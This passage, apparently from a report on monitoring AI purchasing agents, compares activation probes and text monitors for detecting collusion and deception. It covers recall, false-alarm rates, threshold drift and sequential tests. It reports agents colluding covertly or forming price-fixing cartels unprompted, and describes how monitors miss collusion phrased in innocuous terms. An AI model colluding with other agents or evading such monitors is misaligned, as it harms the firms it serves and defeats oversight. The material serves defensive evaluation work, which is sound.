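| Mistral-Small-24B as judge | Public discussion | 0.67 | 25% |
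| Decision probe, best version | Every agent's activations | 0.91 | 45% |
| Word-count classifier | Every agent's prompt and private messages | Not given | 49% |
| Probe trained with decliners | Every agent's activations | 0.99 | 86% |

The methods' ranking doesn't follow how much access each one had. The published recipe had access to every agent's activations and a higher AUROC than the judge, but it caught only about a quarter as many attempts. The tests on decliners showed that most of the 86% comes from detecting the instruction.

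A forced choice between two episodes also makes detection look easier than it is. Mohsin and Rahman paired 300 collusion episodes with matching episodes in which the agents declined. The stance reader picked the collusion episode in 67% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When used as an alarm, it caught only 5% of attempts.

Hollinsworth and colleagues monitored one agent at a time, which is closer to the manufacturer's position. Their probes' small lead in AUROC on SHADE-Arena shrank on BashArena, a second set of tests, to 0.980 against 0.976. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the gap was much wider for Qwen3.5-397B, one of the three largest agents. The best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps in which that agent was pursuing its secret task than a text monitor running on Kimi K3 did.

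The test favoured the probes by hiding both the agent's reasoning and the system prompt from the text monitors. Providers also blocked many requests to the commercial models, so the monitors that used them did worse than they might have. The researchers set each threshold on the test's own honest steps, which guarantees the right false-alarm rate in the test but not in real use.

Their 1% false-alarm rate also applies to each step. If an honest agent takes 30 steps and the errors are independent, it has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^30). The manufacturer should instead take the highest score from each honest negotiation and set its threshold at the level that 1% of those scores exceed.

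*Benchmarking deception probes via black-to-white performance boosts*, a 2025 paper by Parrack and colleagues, measures how much white-box access adds to a monitor. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite it among studies in which probes did at least as well as text monitors, but they also cite a 2026 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which white-box methods didn't help an automated auditor. The manufacturer can measure the gain by giving a judge the transcript alone, and then the same transcript with the purchasing agent's probe score. This is more practical than testing whether the probe beats the judge, because the manufacturer will have the transcript anyway.

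Text monitors also disagree with measures of the outcome. *Colosseum* (2026) uses regret to detect agents that act on a hidden shared goal, not agents that merely discuss one. *Cooperative AI seminar*, a set of slides about the framework by Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, reports that judges using Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini failed to accurately predict collusion as measured by regret. Judges using two Kimi K2 models predicted collusion that the regret measure didn't show. The Kimi judges weren't necessarily wrong, because agents can agree on a plan and then fail to carry it out. The judge models are also older than those an evaluator would use now.

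### Collusion that nobody asked for

Nearly all of these comparisons use agents told to misbehave. When collusion arises without an instruction, text can be better than activations for detecting it, as in Shi and colleagues' environment, where two agents review each other's work. A bug in the character count stops the agents from sending each other enough to check the work properly, but they sometimes accept the work anyway.

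Mohsin and Rahman's word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.89 there, and their probe had 0.50. But when Claude Sonnet 5 judged Rose and colleagues' own runs, it found explicitly stated collusion in only 2 of 229 collusive rounds.

The most likely reason for the difference is that Mohsin and Rahman refer to messages in the channel, whereas the judge used by Rose and colleagues read justifications and reflections. An agent can agree to a favour in the channel and then justify its verdict in ordinary terms. The runs also differed, and the agents in one set may have talked more openly than those in the other.

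The two methods also measure different things. Claude Sonnet 5 looked for explicit collusion, while a word counter can use any difference in vocabulary. If agents write shorter comments when they approve work without checking it, the word counter may detect this even when no one mentions a deal. It would also have had an advantage over the probe if it was trained on labelled examples from this environment, since the probe was trained only on committees. Running both methods on the same messages from the same runs would settle most of this, but nobody seems to have done it.

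Rose and colleagues' probes did a little better than Mohsin and Rahman's, with AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.73 depending on how they combined the two agents. But only two of the combination methods were clearly above chance, Sorted Concatenation at 0.73 and Activation Alignment at 0.64, and both need activations from both agents. Rose and colleagues also labeled rounds as collusion when only one agent colluded, even though they define collusion as something that at least two agents do.

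A second environment, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, let agents find a request for help on a message board and post a solution. In 1,152 runs of four agents each, only four agents posted a solution. The AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but with so few positive cases, even the highest could be due to chance.

Other agents have colluded openly without being asked. The LessWrong post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes a simulated market in which agents had an optional chat channel and the sole goal of maximising profit. Models from every major developer formed cartels, with messages such as "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". A simple text search would find that message, but a probe trained on instructed colluders might miss it. The manufacturer therefore has good reason to run a text monitor even if its probe did better in rehearsals.

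### Ten harmful deals in a thousand

Suppose the manufacturer's agent conducts 1,000 negotiations a year and 10 of them are harmful. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the 990 honest negotiations produce about 9.9 false alarms. If the detector's recall is r, the share of alarms that are true is

10r / (10r + 9.9)

The table applies this to three of Mohsin and Rahman's detectors, and then to a stricter threshold for the two probes.

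| Detector | False-alarm rate | Recall | Harmful deals caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance reader | 1% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 5% |
| Decision probe | 1% | 0.45 | 4.5 | 9.9 | 31% |
| Probe trained with decliners | 1% | 0.86 | 8.6 | 9.9 | 46% |
| Decision probe | 0.1% | 0.24 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 71% |
| Probe trained with decliners | 0.1% | 0.70 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 88% |

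The stance reader used everyone's public messages, and both probes used every agent's activations. None of these recall figures came from an evaluator who could inspect only one agent, so the table shows how alarms behave but doesn't establish what recall the manufacturer should expect.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, more than half of even the best detector's alarms are false, because honest deals outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1. If only one negotiation in 1,000 were harmful, just 8% of its alarms would be true. An alarm therefore gives the manufacturer a reason to look more closely, but not enough evidence to accuse a supplier.

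Even if most alarms are false, a method can still be acceptable if checking them is cheap. Suppose a buyer can review a flagged deal for $100 and each harmful deal costs the firm $6,000. Reviewing the deals flagged by the stance reader would cost about $1,040 a year and save about $3,000. Blocking every flagged order automatically would be much worse, since it would hold up about 20 honest orders for every harmful one.

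The stricter threshold looks attractive, but the manufacturer needs many honest deals to set it. Mohsin and Rahman sort the scores of m honest episodes from lowest to highest and place the threshold at position

k = (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up

where α is the false-alarm rate they want. With 1,000 honest deals and α = 0.01, k is 991, so nine deals score above the threshold. For α = 0.001 the manufacturer needs at least 999 honest deals, and with exactly that many the threshold is the highest score on file. One odd negotiation could then decide where the alarm sits.

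### When the threshold stops holding

The formula keeps false alarms at the chosen rate only if new honest negotiations resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Mohsin and Rahman found that honest agents with a private brief scored higher than expected when the brief used wording that wasn't in the probe's training data. They fixed this by setting the threshold on a wording they had kept out of training. The alarm then went off in 1.0% of honest episodes with a target of 1%, and in 5.6% with a target of 5%.

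Changing the task had a larger effect. Moving a probe and its threshold from committees to code review, or the reverse, left the AUROC above 0.96 but raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. In the example of 1,000 negotiations, a 4% rate would produce about 40 false alarms. Even if recall stayed at 0.86, the share of alarms that were true would fall from 46% to 18%.

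The manufacturer can expect this kind of drift whenever it adds a supplier, buys a different kind of part or updates its model. Recall also tends to fall when agents know someone is watching them.

The manufacturer can reset the threshold using only new honest deals, without examples of collusion, but has to be fairly sure that the deals are honest. In the earlier example, colluders score three standard deviations above honest agents, and one sensor catches 75% of them. If 1% of the deals assumed to be honest are actually rigged, their high scores raise the threshold from 2.33 to about 2.67, and the sensor catches only about 63% of colluders. The manufacturer should check the highest-scoring deals by hand before using them to set a threshold.

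### Evidence from repeated deals

A detector that is too weak to judge one negotiation may still be useful over many. Rose and colleagues describe a sequential test, which updates the evidence after each deal and can stop at any time. The evidence starts at 1, and the evaluator multiplies it after every deal by

p₁(x) / p₀(x)

This is the likelihood ratio used earlier, with p₁ for colluding agents and p₀ for honest ones. The evaluator raises an alarm if the running product ever reaches 1/α, which is 100 for a 1% false-alarm rate.

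The earlier "final offer" example shows why that bound works. Bluffing suppliers used the phrase 80% of the time and honest ones 60%. Hearing it multiplies the evidence of bluffing by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and not hearing it multiplies the evidence by 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. For an honest supplier, the average multiplier is 0.6 × 1.33 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and can't go into debt. That gambler has at most a 1% chance of reaching $100, however long the game lasts.

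Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying, and the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6. If each deal with a colluding supplier adds 0.5 on average, the evidence reaches the bound after about ten deals on average, though some colluding suppliers would take 20 or more. Assuming normal scores with equal spread, a detector this weak would catch only about 9% of cases from a single deal at a 1% false-alarm rate. The phrase "final offer" is even weaker evidence. It adds about 0.09 per deal, so reaching the bound would take roughly 50 deals.

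This calculation assumes that the deals are independent once the evaluator knows whether the supplier is colluding. Deals with one supplier usually aren't, because they share a model, a prompt and a style. Suppose an honest supplier's agent writes in a way that raises every score by 0.7 standard deviations. For a single deal, that increases the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 5%. In the sequential test, each deal adds about 0.2 to the evidence on average instead of subtracting 0.5, so the test will almost certainly flag this supplier, typically after about 25 deals. In principle, the evaluator can account for the dependence by using the probability of each score given all the earlier ones, but that requires a good model of how honest suppliers differ. Comparing each supplier with reruns against an honest stand-in might remove some of the shift.

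The manufacturer may not know how colluders score at all. Rose and colleagues also give a version that uses only honest deals. Let p be the share of honest deals that score at least as high as the new one. The multiplier is then

F(p) = (1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²)

A score that only 1% of honest deals reach multiplies the evidence by about 4.5, and a middling score multiplies it by about 0.64. Four consecutive scores at the 1% level would exceed the bound. Rose and colleagues derived these tests but left testing them on real collusion data to future work.

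A sequential test is also slow to detect a change in a supplier's behavior. After 20 honest deals that each subtract 0.5, the logarithm is about −10, and a supplier that begins to collude would need about 29 more deals to set off the alarm. CUSUM, an older method that Mohsin and Rahman include among their ways of combining scores, can avoid this delay by never letting the logarithm fall below zero. It would set off the alarm after about ten bad deals, but it loses the guarantee and, given enough time, will raise a false alarm about every honest supplier.

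### Matching the method to the question

The best method depends on which of the three original questions the manufacturer is asking.

| Question | Methods | Access needed | Best evidence | Claim the evaluator may make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the purchasing agent joining in something improper? | Read its prompt and reasoning; rerun it without the proposal; apply a probe tested in rehearsals | The purchasing agent's prompt, reasoning and activations | A written agreement to break the rule, or a breach that disappears when the proposal does; for probes, Hollinsworth and colleagues' results on single agents | "Our agent agreed to split the order", or "We found no sign of this, using checks that caught a stated share of rehearsed cases" |
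| Is the supplier's agent deceiving or exploiting it? | Check claims against outside facts; change one fact between runs; compare evidence over repeated deals | The transcript and outside records; a test copy for experiments; a disclosed prompt or score if available | A statement that records contradict, or a claim that changes with something irrelevant to its truth | "The stock claim was false", or "The rival buyer appears mostly when we say we are in a hurry", without a claim about intent |
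| Is the joint outcome harmful? | Compare prices; calculate regret; search the order system for broken rules | The contract, competing quotes and the firm's own orders | A rule broken on the record, or a better quote for the same goods | "We paid $6,000 more than the best competing quote", without a claim about the cause |
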